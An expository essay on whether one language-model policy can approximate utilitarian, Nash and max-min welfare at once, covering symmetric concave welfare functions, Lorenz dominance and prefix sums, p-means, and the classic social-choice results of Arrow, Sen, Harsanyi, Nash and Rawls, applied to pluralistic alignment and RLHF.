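# Can one policy approximate utilitarian, Nash and max-min welfare at once? Symmetric concave welfare functions and pluralistic alignment

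## One policy and three ways to weigh people's interests

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person. A social welfare function combines several people's utilities into one score, so that a planner can rank outcomes that affect all of them. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the utilities. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash for his theory of bargaining, is their product. Max-min welfare is the utility of the worst-off person.

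These rules can each choose a different allocation. *Fair welfare maximization* (Goel, Meyerson and Weber, 2008) gives the example of dividing one unit of food between two people, the first of whom gets twice as much utility from any given amount. The sum of their utilities is largest when the first person receives four fifths of the food, the minimum is largest when the second person receives four fifths, and the product is largest when they split it evenly.

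Developers of language models face the same choice on a larger scale, because one model answers many people who want different things from it. But they may not have to choose. One way of answering might do fairly well by all three measures, the sum, the product and the minimum, even if it is not the best by any of them.

### Policies, lotteries and utility vectors

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, therefore define a policy as a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. For a fixed prompt, the policy is a lottery over responses that is the same for everyone who asks.

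A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests the decision affects. Suppose stakeholder i gets utility uᵢ(y) from response y, and the lottery draws y with probability p(y). The stakeholder's expected utility is then

Uᵢ = Σ p(y) uᵢ(y), summed over all responses y.

The lottery's utility vector is the list (U₁, …, Uₙ), with one entry per stakeholder. A whole policy also has a utility vector, which averages each stakeholder's utility over the prompts that people send. Utility vectors also apply outside chat. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study systems that act step by step. There, a policy gives a distribution over actions in each situation, and a person's utility is the average reward they collect over time.

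Randomising makes the set of achievable utility vectors convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. If a developer tosses a fair coin to choose between any two lotteries, every stakeholder's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries would give. A biased coin can reach any other point on the line between them. A developer who had to commit to a single response would have none of these compromises to choose from.

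### What pluralistic alignment asks for

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the branch of it that treats disagreement among people as part of the target, where standard methods treat it as noise to average away. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works in and around the area. Its vocabulary comes largely from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap that distinguishes three forms of pluralism:

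- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or as one response that combines them. The name alludes to the "Overton window", the range of opinion that a public finds acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model takes a stated perspective, such as a value or a culture, and answers in a way that faithfully reflects it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen reference population would give it.

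Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer would set out the cases for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving access as it is. A steerable model told to prioritise people with limited mobility would answer accordingly. If 50 per cent of residents favoured the first option, 30 per cent the second and 20 per cent the third, a distributional model would give the three answers in those proportions.

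Overton pluralism leaves much to decide in common. Everyone gets the same policy, and the definition fixes which views must appear but not their order, emphasis or length, which readers will disagree about. Distributional pluralism also gives everyone the same policy, a lottery over answers whose probabilities are set by the share of the population that holds each view. A developer can still ask whether matching those shares serves people well. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a harmful opinion would appear as often as people hold it.

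Steerable pluralism comes closest to removing the common choice, since each user can have a different policy. But somebody must still decide how far users may steer the model and what to give the majority who never state a perspective. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) concedes that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, which is why the company invests in personalisation. It also calls a model's defaults "powerful" and asks the public to help shape them. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four candidate responses to each of several prompts. Their rankings agreed roughly 80 per cent of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's written rules. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where any default is bound to disappoint someone.

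The roadmap uses welfare functions to test models. In Sorensen and colleagues' jury-pluralistic benchmark, each juror assigns a utility to a response, and a welfare function combines these utilities into one score. Adjusting one number in the function moves the score from the utilitarian sum through Nash welfare to max-min. Wu and Bodhwani point out that raising the welfare of the worst-off group does not necessarily preserve the range of views in a population, and they want evaluations that pursue both goals to report results on each.

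Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training chatbots. It collects many people's judgements about which of two responses is better, fits one scoring function to all the judgements, and trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, under idealised conditions, this score ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a response to an alternative.

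Such a score can hide large losses. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, an assistant helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users rate information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, as less helpful than other content, so training makes the assistant mention it less often. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford college. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe the usual result of RLHF as a "single majoritarian compromise". That description fits the Pell Grant case, but Borda count is not majority rule. Halpern and colleagues note that it can rank a broadly acceptable response above one that a narrow majority favours.

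### The welfare functions and how to compare them

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family. For n stakeholders, the p-mean of a utility vector is

Mₚ(U) = ((U₁ᵖ + … + Uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product), and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of p give more weight to people who have little. Sorensen and colleagues write the same family in terms of "inequality aversion", which is 1 − p. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that a small change in p can change the best policy dramatically, which makes it uncomfortable to pick one value in advance.

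A wider class drops the formula and keeps only the properties that make a score look fair. Goel and Meyerson (2004), in *Simultaneous Optimization via Approximate Majorization for Concave Profits or Convex Costs*, consider every function W of the utility vector that meets four conditions:

- W is symmetric: exchanging two people's utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- W is concave: the average of two vectors scores at least the average of their scores.
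- W never falls when someone's utility rises and nobody else's changes.
- W is zero when everyone's utility is zero.

Symmetry and concavity together formalize fairness. Symmetry means that utilities of (9, 1) and (1, 9) score the same, and concavity then means that their average, (5, 5), scores at least as well. Every p-mean with p at or below 1 has both properties. So does the total utility of the two worst-off people, which is not a p-mean when there are more than two stakeholders. A weighted sum that counts one person double is not symmetric, and the sum of squares is not concave because it rewards inequality. The raw product is not concave either, since doubling everyone's utility more than doubles it. The geometric mean is concave and has the same best outcome as the product, so it is the safer form of Nash welfare for measuring how far an outcome falls short.

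The approximation factor, α, is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare a policy achieves. A factor of 1 means the policy is optimal, and a factor of 2 means it achieves half the best possible welfare. Some researchers report the inverse, so the approximation of 0.60 in Kim and colleagues' work is a factor of about 1.67.

### Three responses, three stakeholders

Suppose three stakeholders share one model, which has three possible responses to some prompt. Each response is useful to only one stakeholder. The first response is worth 12 to the first stakeholder, the second is worth 4 to the second, and the third is worth 1 to the third. A lottery over the responses with probabilities (p₁, p₂, p₃) therefore gives the utility vector (12p₁, 4p₂, p₃).

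The sum, 12p₁ + 4p₂ + p₃, is largest when all the probability goes to the first response, which gives utilities (12, 0, 0). The product is 48p₁p₂p₃. The values 12, 4 and 1 affect only the constant 48, so the best lottery gives each response probability one third, and the utilities are (4, 4/3, 1/3). The minimum is largest when all three utilities equal a common level t. That takes probabilities t/12, t/4 and t, which add up to 1 when t is 3/4, so the lottery is (1/16, 3/16, 3/4), with the most probability on the response that creates the least value.

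| Lottery | Utilities | Sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum (1, 0, 0) | (12, 0, 0) | 12 (factor 1) | 0 (no finite factor) | 0 (no finite factor) |
| Nash optimum (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (4, 4/3, 1/3) | 5.67 (factor 2.12) | 1.21 (factor 1) | 0.33 (factor 2.25) |
| Max-min optimum (1/16, 3/16, 3/4) | (3/4, 3/4, 3/4) | 2.25 (factor 5.33) | 0.75 (factor 1.62) | 0.75 (factor 1) |

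The utilitarian optimum leaves two people with nothing, so its Nash and max-min welfare are both zero. The max-min optimum yields less than one fifth of the achievable total. The Nash optimum is within a factor of 2.25 of the best value on all three measures, so it looks like a natural compromise here, though one small example cannot show that it is one in general. If the stakeholders are groups of equal size, and each group would give the answer it values, a distributionally pluralistic model would also give each answer one third of the time. This match depends on no response serving two groups at once.

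The best lottery changes quickly as p rises from 0 (Nash welfare) towards 1 (utilitarian welfare). Its probabilities are proportional to 12, 4 and 1, each raised to the power p/(1 − p), so the first response has a probability of 33 per cent at p = 0, 71 per cent at p = 1/2 and 96 per cent at p = 3/4.

All these figures apply the welfare function to expected utilities. One objection is that nobody receives an expected utility, because two of the three stakeholders get nothing from whichever response the model draws. Scoring each realised outcome and then averaging would give every lottery in the example a Nash and a max-min welfare of zero. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of communication strategies in generative AI tools, measures welfare over realised outcomes. According to Kim and colleagues, that method suits cases where a single run matters, while the welfare of expected utilities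 suits a policy that runs many times and whose rewards accumulate. A chatbot that the same groups consult every day is like the second case, unlike a single irreversible decision, where a fair chance of a good result may be little comfort to the people who lose the draw.

### The question, stated precisely

A policy can do well on the utilitarian, Nash and max-min objectives and still do badly on another symmetric concave welfare function. A fair coin toss between the utilitarian and max-min lotteries gives utilities (6.375, 0.375, 0.375), with factors of 1.68 for the sum, 1.26 for the geometric mean and 2 for the minimum. The total utility of the two worst-off stakeholders is also a symmetric concave function. The coin toss gives them only 0.75, whereas the lottery (1/4, 3/4, 0) gives utilities (3, 3, 0) and so a total of 3 for its two worst-off. The coin toss therefore has a factor of 4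 on this measure.

The requirement therefore has to cover every symmetric concave welfare function W, with the same small number α for all of them. Goel and Meyerson call a lottery with utility vector U a simultaneous α-approximation if W(U) ≥ W(V)/α for every such W and every achievable vector V. They proved that when the achievable vectors form a convex set, one always exists with α logarithmic in certain parameters of the problem.

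Finding it requires knowing the vectors, which in the example means knowing the numbers 12, 4 and 1 and that they are in the same units. Alamdari and colleagues observe that doubling one person's rewards can change which policy maximises the sum, even though that person would behave exactly the same. Comparisons like those RLHF collects may reveal even less. If the three stakeholders compare any two of the responses without error, one prefers the first, one prefers the second, and one is indifferent. Every comparison is therefore a tie, all three Borda counts are equal, and the data would be identical if the values were 1, 1 and 1.

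## When every symmetric concave welfare function agrees (1905–1983)

A lottery with an approximation factor of 1 for every symmetric concave welfare function would be the best choice under all of them. Economists came to this idea through income statistics. They wanted to know when one income distribution is better than another whichever welfare function a judge prefers, and their test requires only sorting and adding.

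### The Lorenz curve and the principle of transfers

In 1905 Max Lorenz, an American doctoral student, proposed a way to graph the concentration of wealth. His method orders a population from poorest to richest and plots the share of the total that goes to the poorest 10 per cent, the poorest 20 per cent and so on. The graph is a straight diagonal line when incomes are equal and a curve that sags below that line when they are not. Goel and colleagues quote Lorenz's rule for reading it: "as the bow is bent, concentration increases".

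The curve shows how unequal incomes are, but not why inequality is harmful. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, argued that the harm is a loss of total welfare. He assumed that total welfare is the sum of individual welfare, that income produces welfare in the same way for everyone, and that each further pound adds less than the one before. Under these assumptions, sharing income equally gives the largest total. Dalton defined inequality as the welfare attainable under equal sharing divided by the welfare actually attained, which is an early approximation factor. Its value depends on the formula relating income to welfare, which Dalton admitted nobody knew.

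Dalton therefore looked for a principle that would hold under any formula of this kind. Inequality falls when income moves from a richer person to a poorer one, as long as the transfer does not more than reverse their positions. Dalton credited the economist Arthur Pigou with the idea, and economists now call it the Pigou–Dalton principle of transfers.

Some familiar statistics fail this test. The mean deviation, the average distance of incomes from the mean, does not change when a tax on people just above the mean pays for "additional comforts for millionaires". The standard deviation passes. Dalton acknowledged that the principle has a narrow scope. It can compare two distributions only if they have the same total and the same number of people, and even then not always.

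### The theorem in prefix sums

The prefix sum Pₖ(U) is the total utility of the k worst-off stakeholders under the utility vector U. To find it, sort the utilities from smallest to largest and add up the first k. The theorem concerns any two vectors U and V of non-negative utilities for the same number of stakeholders:

W(U) ≥ W(V) for every symmetric concave welfare function W, exactly when Pₖ(U) ≥ Pₖ(V) for every k from 1 to n.

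The mathematicians G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya published the version for equal totals in 1929, and Miodrag Tomić extended it to unequal totals in 1949. According to *A Tale of Three Coauthors* (2023), mathematicians often credit the inequality to a 1932 paper by Jovan Karamata, although Issai Schur had published it, or something that implies it, in 1923.

The terminology is also inconsistent. Arnold (2007), in *Majorization*, recalls that researchers in different fields kept reinventing the idea under new names. Mathematicians say that the more unequal vector, which is worse for welfare, "majorizes" the other. Economists say that the better vector "Lorenz-dominates" the other, and add "weakly" when the totals may differ.

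Half of the theorem follows because every prefix sum is itself a symmetric concave welfare function, so if all such functions favour U, the prefix sums must too. The prefix sum Pₖ is the smallest total that any group of k stakeholders has, and a minimum of sums is concave. Pₖ is also symmetric, never falls when someone gains, and is zero at the zero vector.

### Why transfers drive the result

The other half depends on transfers. Suppose two people have utilities (9, 1) and 2 units move from the richer to the poorer, giving (7, 3). The new vector is three quarters of (9, 1) plus one quarter of (1, 9), so any symmetric concave function gives it at least as high a value as (9, 1). The same argument works for any transfer that meets Dalton's condition, so no such transfer lowers the value of a symmetric concave function.

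It remains to show that suitable transfers always exist. Sort both vectors from poorest to richest, and suppose first that U and V have the same total and that U has the larger prefix sums. Find the poorest position at which V has more than U, and move utility from there to the nearest poorer position at which V has less, until one of the two positions matches U. Each transfer makes at least one more position match, so V becomes U after at most n − 1 transfers.

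If U has the larger total, one more step completes the argument. Mosler, in *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures*, uses the fact that transfers can turn V into some intermediate vector, which gifts can then turn into U. A gift cannot lower a welfare function that never falls when someone gains.

In the three-response example, a lottery that gives the first response with probability 2/5 and the third with probability 3/5 has utilities (4.8, 0, 0.6), while the Nash optimum has utilities (4, 4/3, 1/3). The first and third stakeholders both prefer the new lottery, so it would win a vote by two to one. But its prefix sums, (0, 0.6, 5.4), are smaller at every position than those of the Nash optimum, (0.33, 1.67, 5.67), so by the theorem no symmetric concave welfare function ranks the new lottery higher.

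The new lottery's sorted utilities are (0, 0.6, 4.8). Transferring 0.73 from the best-off to the middle position gives (0, 1.33, 4.07), and transferring 0.33 from the best-off to the worst-off gives (0.33, 1.33, 3.73). Adding 0.27 to the best-off then gives (0.33, 1.33, 4), the sorted utilities of the Nash optimum.

For welfare functions that add up a separate score f(Uᵢ) for each person, algebra gives a shorter proof. Niculescu and Popovici (2006), in *The Extension of Majorization Inequalities Within the Framework of Relative Convexity*, use a rearrangement known as Abel summation. Sort both vectors and drop any position where they are equal. Let sₖ be the slope of the straight line that joins the values of f at Vₖ and Uₖ. Then

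W(U) − W(V) = Σ (sₖ − sₖ₊₁)(Pₖ(U) − Pₖ(V)) + sₙ(Pₙ(U) − Pₙ(V)),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. The slopes of a concave function fall as utility rises, so no term in the sum is negative. With equal totals the last term vanishes, and f need only be concave. With unequal totals the last term survives, and f must also never fall, which is the condition that Tomić's version adds.

All this depends on the principle of transfers, which not everyone accepts. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, argue that its modern form may not fit the way people perceive inequality, and that Pigou and Dalton had left room for other versions. Mosler describes one alternative that counts only transfers from people above a fixed line to people below it. Someone who holds that view need not care about a transfer from a billionaire to a millionaire, and may use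 welfare functions outside the symmetric concave class, which the theorem does not cover. Applying the principle to utility also assumes that a unit lost by one person equals a unit gained by another, which is a stronger assumption than it would be for money.

### Economists adopt the theorem

The mathematics was forty years old when economists first used it, Serge-Christophe Kolm in 1969 and Anthony Atkinson in 1970. In a tribute to Atkinson, Aaberge and colleagues (2017) report that he learned of Kolm's paper only after a journal had accepted his own.

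Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, compared income distributions with the same mean and showed that Lorenz curves rank two of them exactly when a whole class of welfare functions agrees on which is better. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) call this result surprising. Economists had treated the Lorenz curve mainly as a description, but the result gave it an ethical meaning. The result can also be read in terms of risk. If an observer has an equal chance of being anyone in the population, a concave welfare function corresponds to the observer disliking risk, and one distribution dominates another when every such risk-averse observer would choose it.

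Atkinson's welfare functions added up a score for each person. Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and David Starrett removed that restriction in 1973, which admitted functions such as the total utility of the two worst-off. The prefix-sum test is the same for this larger class. Mosler's survey shows that the still larger class of symmetric quasi-concave functions also gives the same order. That class includes the product of utilities, so for this test it makes no difference whether Nash welfare means the product or the geometric mean.

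Anthony Shorrocks dealt with unequal totals in 1983, using what he called generalized Lorenz curves to compare incomes between countries. An ordinary Lorenz curve plots Pₖ/Pₙ, the share of the total that the k poorest receive. Shorrocks's curve plots Pₖ/n, so it also reflects the size of the total. In the three-response example the max-min optimum gives everyone 3/4, so its ordinary Lorenz curve is the diagonal and no other lottery can have a higher one. The same would be true of a policy that gave everyone one hundredth as much. Comparing generalized curves shows how much of the total is given up for that equality.

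### When the curves cross

The prefix sums of the three optima are as follows.

| Lottery | Utilities, worst-off first | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum | (0, 0, 12) | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Nash optimum | (1/3, 4/3, 4) | 1/3 | 5/3 | 17/3 |
| Max-min optimum | (3/4, 3/4, 3/4) | 3/4 | 3/2 | 9/4 |

The max-min optimum gives the worst-off stakeholder 3/4, against 1/3 under the Nash optimum. It gives the two worst-off less together, 3/2 against 5/3, and its total is much lower. The curves therefore cross and neither lottery dominates, so some symmetric concave welfare functions rank the max-min optimum higher and others the Nash optimum. The utilitarian optimum's curve crosses both of the others. No lottery could dominate all the rest, because it would then maximize the sum, the geometric mean and the minimum, which have different optima here.

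The theorem cannot identify a best policy here because it compares vectors using transfers that the developer has no way to carry out. Starting from the Nash optimum, shifting one percentage point of probability from the first response to the third lowers the first stakeholder's utility by 0.12 and raises the third's by only 0.01. The welfare functions differ on whether that change is an improvement.

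Curves can cross even when no utility is lost. In an example from Goel and Meyerson, three people share a total of 6, and twice the first person's amount plus the second person's can be at most 3. The allocation (1, 1, 4) does the most for the worst-off person, while (0, 3, 3) does the most for the two worst-off together. Their prefix sums are (1, 2, 6) and (0, 3, 6), and no feasible allocation has both a first prefix sum of 1 and a second of 3. Goel and Meyerson therefore relax dominance, requiring only that each prefix sum come within a common factor of its best value.

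### Atkinson's parameter and the p-means

Atkinson took a different way out, which was to make the judge's attitude to inequality explicit. His welfare functions have one parameter, ε, which *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes as the "relative inequality aversion" of the judge. For each distribution he then asked what level, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good. Applied to utilities, this equally distributed equivalent is

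((U₁^(1−ε) + … + Uₙ^(1−ε)) / n)^(1/(1−ε)),

which is the p-mean with p = 1 − ε. Dalton had already come across two members of the family. A logarithmic link between income and welfare led him to the geometric mean, and a reciprocal one led him to the harmonic mean, which is the case p = −1.

Whether the Nash or the max-min optimum ranks higher depends on the choice of p. The max-min optimum has a p-mean of 0.75 for every p. The Nash optimum has a p-mean of 1.89 at p = 1, 1.21 at p = 0, exactly 0.75 at p = −1, and 0.56 at p = −2. Since a p-mean never falls as p rises, the Nash optimum ranks higher for p above −1 and the max-min optimum ranks higher for p below −1. The harmonic mean (p = −1) of the Nash optimum equals the max-min level whenever each response serves a single stakeholder, so the tie does not depend on the particular values 12, 4 and 1.

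Every p-mean with p at most 1 belongs to the symmetric concave class. Symmetry and monotonicity follow directly from the formula, and the score is zero when everyone has zero. To prove concavity, note that Mₚ ranks vectors in the same way as a sum of concave functions: Uᵢᵖ for p between 0 and 1, log Uᵢ for p = 0, and −Uᵢᵖ for negative p. A mixture of two vectors that each score at least 1 therefore also scores at least 1. Take any U and V with positive scores a and b. Multiplying every utility by a constant multiplies the p-mean by the same constant, so U/a and V/b each score 1. Mixing them with weights a/(a + b) and b/(a + b) gives (U + V)/(a + b), which scores at least 1. So U + V scores at least a + b, and by halving we find that the average of U and V scores at least the average of their scores. The minimum is the limit as p goes to −∞, so it is concave too. Concavity fails above p =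 1. At p = 2, for example, (9, 1) and (1, 9) each score 6.4, but their average, (5, 5), scores only 5.

Why this family and no other? *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) lists the axioms that economists use to single it out:

- Monotonicity: the score rises when someone gains and nobody loses.
- Symmetry: exchanging two people's utilities changes nothing.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: people who fare the same in two outcomes have no influence on which outcome ranks higher.
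- Independence of common scale: multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number leaves the ranking alone.
- The Pigou–Dalton principle: a transfer from richer to poorer raises the score.

A theorem by Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman shows that any continuous ranking of three or more people's utilities that satisfies the first four axioms can be represented by a sum of powers or logarithms. The transfer principle then restricts the power to p below 1. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) includes the utilitarian sum and the minimum as limiting cases, because transfers don't change the sum and gains to anyone but the worst-off don't change the minimum. These axioms determine only a ranking. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, adds two more that fix the scale of the score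 and so give the p-mean itself. An approximation factor requires that scale, since a sum of logarithms ranks outcomes as the geometric mean does but can be negative.

Kim and colleagues describe the p-means as the only welfare functions that satisfy several key axioms, including monotonicity, symmetry and independence of scale. The result relies heavily on another axiom, independence of unconcerned agents, which says that people unaffected by a choice should not change how the options are ranked. This axiom is open to dispute. Suppose two people could have utilities (1, 4) or (2, 2), a third person is unaffected, and we rank the options by the total utility of the two worst-off. If the third person has 10, (1, 4) ranks higher, at 5 against 4. If the third person has 0, (2, 2) ranks higher, at 2 against 1. A judge who cares about relative position may find that reversal reasonable. Like this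 total, the welfare function behind the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, weights people by rank and is not a p-mean.

The difference matters for anyone seeking a single compromise. The fair coin toss between the utilitarian and max-min optima does very badly on the total of the two worst-off, but it comes within a factor of 2 of the best value under every p-mean with p at most 1.

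## What each objective assumes about comparing people (1950–1980)

Computing the prefix sums involves sorting and adding people's utilities, and both steps assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Between 1950 and 1980, economists worked out which comparisons the sum, the product and the minimum each require, and how little a planner can do without any comparisons.

### Arrow's and Sen's impossibility results

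In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could turn its members' rankings of three or more options into one social ranking. He thought comparing utilities between people had no meaning, so he let a rule use only the rankings. He also required that the rule follow any unanimous preference, and that its ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Only a dictatorship, in which the same person's strict preferences always prevail, meets these conditions.

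In 1970, Amartya Sen recast the problem in terms of a rule that takes a list of utility functions, one per person, and returns a social ranking. An invariance condition limits the information the rule may use by requiring the same ranking for any two lists that carry the same usable information. Under Arrow's assumption, the ranking must stay the same when we apply any increasing function to each person's utilities, even if the function differs from person to person.

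A dictatorship treats people differently because of their names, so no rule remains if the rule must also ignore names. To prove this for two people, suppose a rule compares outcomes by their utility vectors alone and ranks one outcome above another whenever it is better for everyone. Since the rule ignores names, (4, 1) and (1, 4) must tie. Now relabel the first person's 4 as 5 and the second person's 1 as 2. This doesn't change how either person ranks the outcomes, so (5, 2) and (1, 4) must also tie. But (5, 2) is better for both people than (4, 1), so it must rank above (1, 4), which is a contradiction.

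People's choices can reveal more than rankings. If someone chooses consistently among lotteries, in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made precise in the 1940s, those choices also show how large one gain is relative to another. They determine the person's utilities up to an arbitrary zero and unit. Sen showed that this cardinal information does not help if each person's zero and unit remain separate. The two-person proof already covers his case because a straight line passes through any two points, so a change of zero and unit can do all the relabelling. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, use this fact to prove that rankings and cardinal utilities with separate zeros and units are equivalent here. Comparing the sizes of two gains takes at least three options, and Arrow's independence condition lets the rule use only two at a time.

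One way out is to drop independence. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds them up across people. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, report Arrow's criticism that adding an option everyone considers the worst can change the order at the top of the ranking. They think this criticism loses its force if the worst imaginable outcome is always among the options. The other way out is to allow some comparison between people, and the case for each objective depends on which comparison is allowed.

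### Harsanyi's theorem and the sum

The economist John Harsanyi started from lotteries. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, concluded that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem needs three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some social utility.
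- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

The third assumption implies that social utility W depends only on the utility vector. Now toss a fair coin between lotteries with vectors U and V. The resulting vector is their average, and because society ranks by expected utility, the social utility of the toss is the average of W(U) and W(V). The same holds for a biased coin with the matching weights. Only a linear function, possibly with a constant added, respects every such mixture, so

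W(U) = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ + c.

The theorem does not determine the weights, which may be zero or negative. They become positive if society must approve any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. Ignoring people's names makes the weights equal, but only once someone has chosen the units of utility. Two people with identical preferences can have different influence just because the planner recorded their utilities on different scales, and d'Aspremont and Gevers's survey finds "no clue" in Harsanyi's model about which scales to use. Harsanyi held that whether the weights are objective or a value judgement depends on how much factual information the planner has about people.

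*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites the theorem to justify training language models on the average utility of their users. Its statistical model supplies the unit that the theorem lacks by assuming that random noise of the same size affects every user's choices. Under this assumption, a user who chooses very consistently must have strong preferences. If some users are instead more careful when they compare responses, the average will give them extra weight.

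The sum can also be justified without lotteries. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, keep Arrow's independence condition, ignore names and count any gain without a loss as an improvement. They also assume that people's units of utility are comparable but their zeros are not. For example, subtracting 1 from the first person's utilities and 4 from the second person's turns the outcomes (1, 5) and (2, 4) into (0, 1) and (1, 0), which tie because names do not matter. The original outcomes must therefore tie too. Repeated sorting and subtracting shows that any two vectors with equal sums tie, so only the sum can matter.

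The argument also explains why utilitarianism is indifferent to how utility is distributed. A planner who knows only how much each person gains or loses cannot tell who is worse off, and so cannot favour that person.

### Nash bargaining and the product

John Nash's 1950 theory concerns two people who can agree on any outcome in a convex set of utility pairs. If they fail to agree, they get a fixed disagreement outcome. Nash looked for a rule that picks one agreement and satisfies four conditions:

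- Efficiency: no achievable agreement is better for both people.
- Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing either person's zero or unit does not change the agreement.
- Independence: removing agreements that the rule did not pick does not change its choice.

The only such rule maximises the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement outcome. Utilities can be rescaled so that both disagreement utilities are 0 and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). Every achievable pair (x, y) then satisfies x + y ≤ 2, because otherwise a small step from (1, 1) towards that pair would raise the product. If the set is enlarged to the whole triangle of non-negative pairs with x + y ≤ 2, it becomes symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1). Removing the added pairs does not change that choice.

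Nash's independence condition is about shrinking a set of options, whereas Arrow's is about the information used to rank a pair. Critics of Nash's theory often attack his condition, but *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) limits that criticism to cases where the agreement should reflect bargaining power, and proposes a weaker condition for them. The criticism does not apply where the welfare function comes from outside, as it does when a developer chooses a policy. Scale invariance is then the condition to question. In the three-response example, scale invariance is why the Nash optimum does not depend on the values 12, 4 and 1, which is an advantage if the units are arbitrary but wastes information if they are not.

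In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) applied the product from bargaining to social welfare. They replaced the disagreement outcome with an "origin", an outcome that is among the worst for everyone, and proved that the Nash function is the only one that meets their criteria. When all utilities are positive gains from this origin, the argument for the sum also works for the product, with division in place of subtraction. For example, (2, 6) and (3, 4) both have a product of 12. Dividing the first person's utilities by 2 and the second person's by 4 gives (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), which tie because they differ only in who gets which utility.

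Each person keeps a separate unit, but this way around Sen's result still relies on some comparison between people, because the zero marks a point that has the same status for everybody. D'Aspremont and Gevers's survey counts the zero as comparable information for that reason. Moving one person's zero can change which outcome has the largest product.

### Rawls, leximin and the minimum

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that social institutions should work to the advantage of the least advantaged. He measured advantage by "primary goods", such as basic liberties, not by utility. Economists studied a version that used utility, and also a refinement that Sen named leximin. If the worst-off fare equally well in two outcomes, leximin compares the second worst-off, and so on.

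Max-min requires the planner to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities must therefore leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Suppose a rule ranks (2, 3) above (1, 4), favoring the worse-off person. An increasing function can keep 1, 2 and 3 the same and change 4 to 1,000, so the rule must also rank (2, 3) above (1, 1000). Since the sizes of gains have no meaning, a rule must favor either the worse-off person in every such conflict or the better-off person in every one.

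D'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 paper proves this formally. It adds the independence of unconcerned agents, which means that nobody else's utility affects a conflict between two people. The rule must then either always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off one. Excluding the rule that always sides with the best-off leaves leximin. The extreme priority that critics of leximin dislike therefore results largely from not measuring gains.

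Comparing welfare levels does not single out the worst-off without the independence of unconcerned agents. Louis Gevers in 1979 and Kevin Roberts in 1980 studied what else is possible, and Blackorby and Bossert give the result for continuous rankings that ignore names and respect unanimous gains. Every such ranking depends only on the welfare level at one fixed position, which may be the worst-off, the median or the best-off. Only the minimum is concave, so adding the principle of transfers rules out the others. Leximin is not continuous and no single numerical score represents it, so an approximation factor can apply to the minimum but not to leximin.

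A planner who can compare both levels and gains still has few rules to choose from. Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that, for three or more people, the same fairness conditions leave only leximin and rules that follow the sum whenever the sums differ. Roberts (2006), looking back at this research, stresses that even with both kinds of comparison the available rules must ignore a range of distributional questions. The p-means between the sum and the minimum require still more information, in the form of a fixed zero point.

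### Rankings survive more than approximation factors do

For each ranking, the table lists changes to the utilities that never alter it. The constants a and b are the same for everyone, aᵢ and bᵢ may differ between people, and every b and bᵢ is positive.

| Ranking by | Changes that leave it unaltered | What the planner compares |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | aᵢ + bUᵢ: a common change of unit, separate changes of zero | Gains and losses |
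| Product | bᵢUᵢ: separate changes of unit, with zeros fixed | Each person's proportional gains from zero |
| Minimum or leximin | f(Uᵢ): any common increasing function f | Levels |
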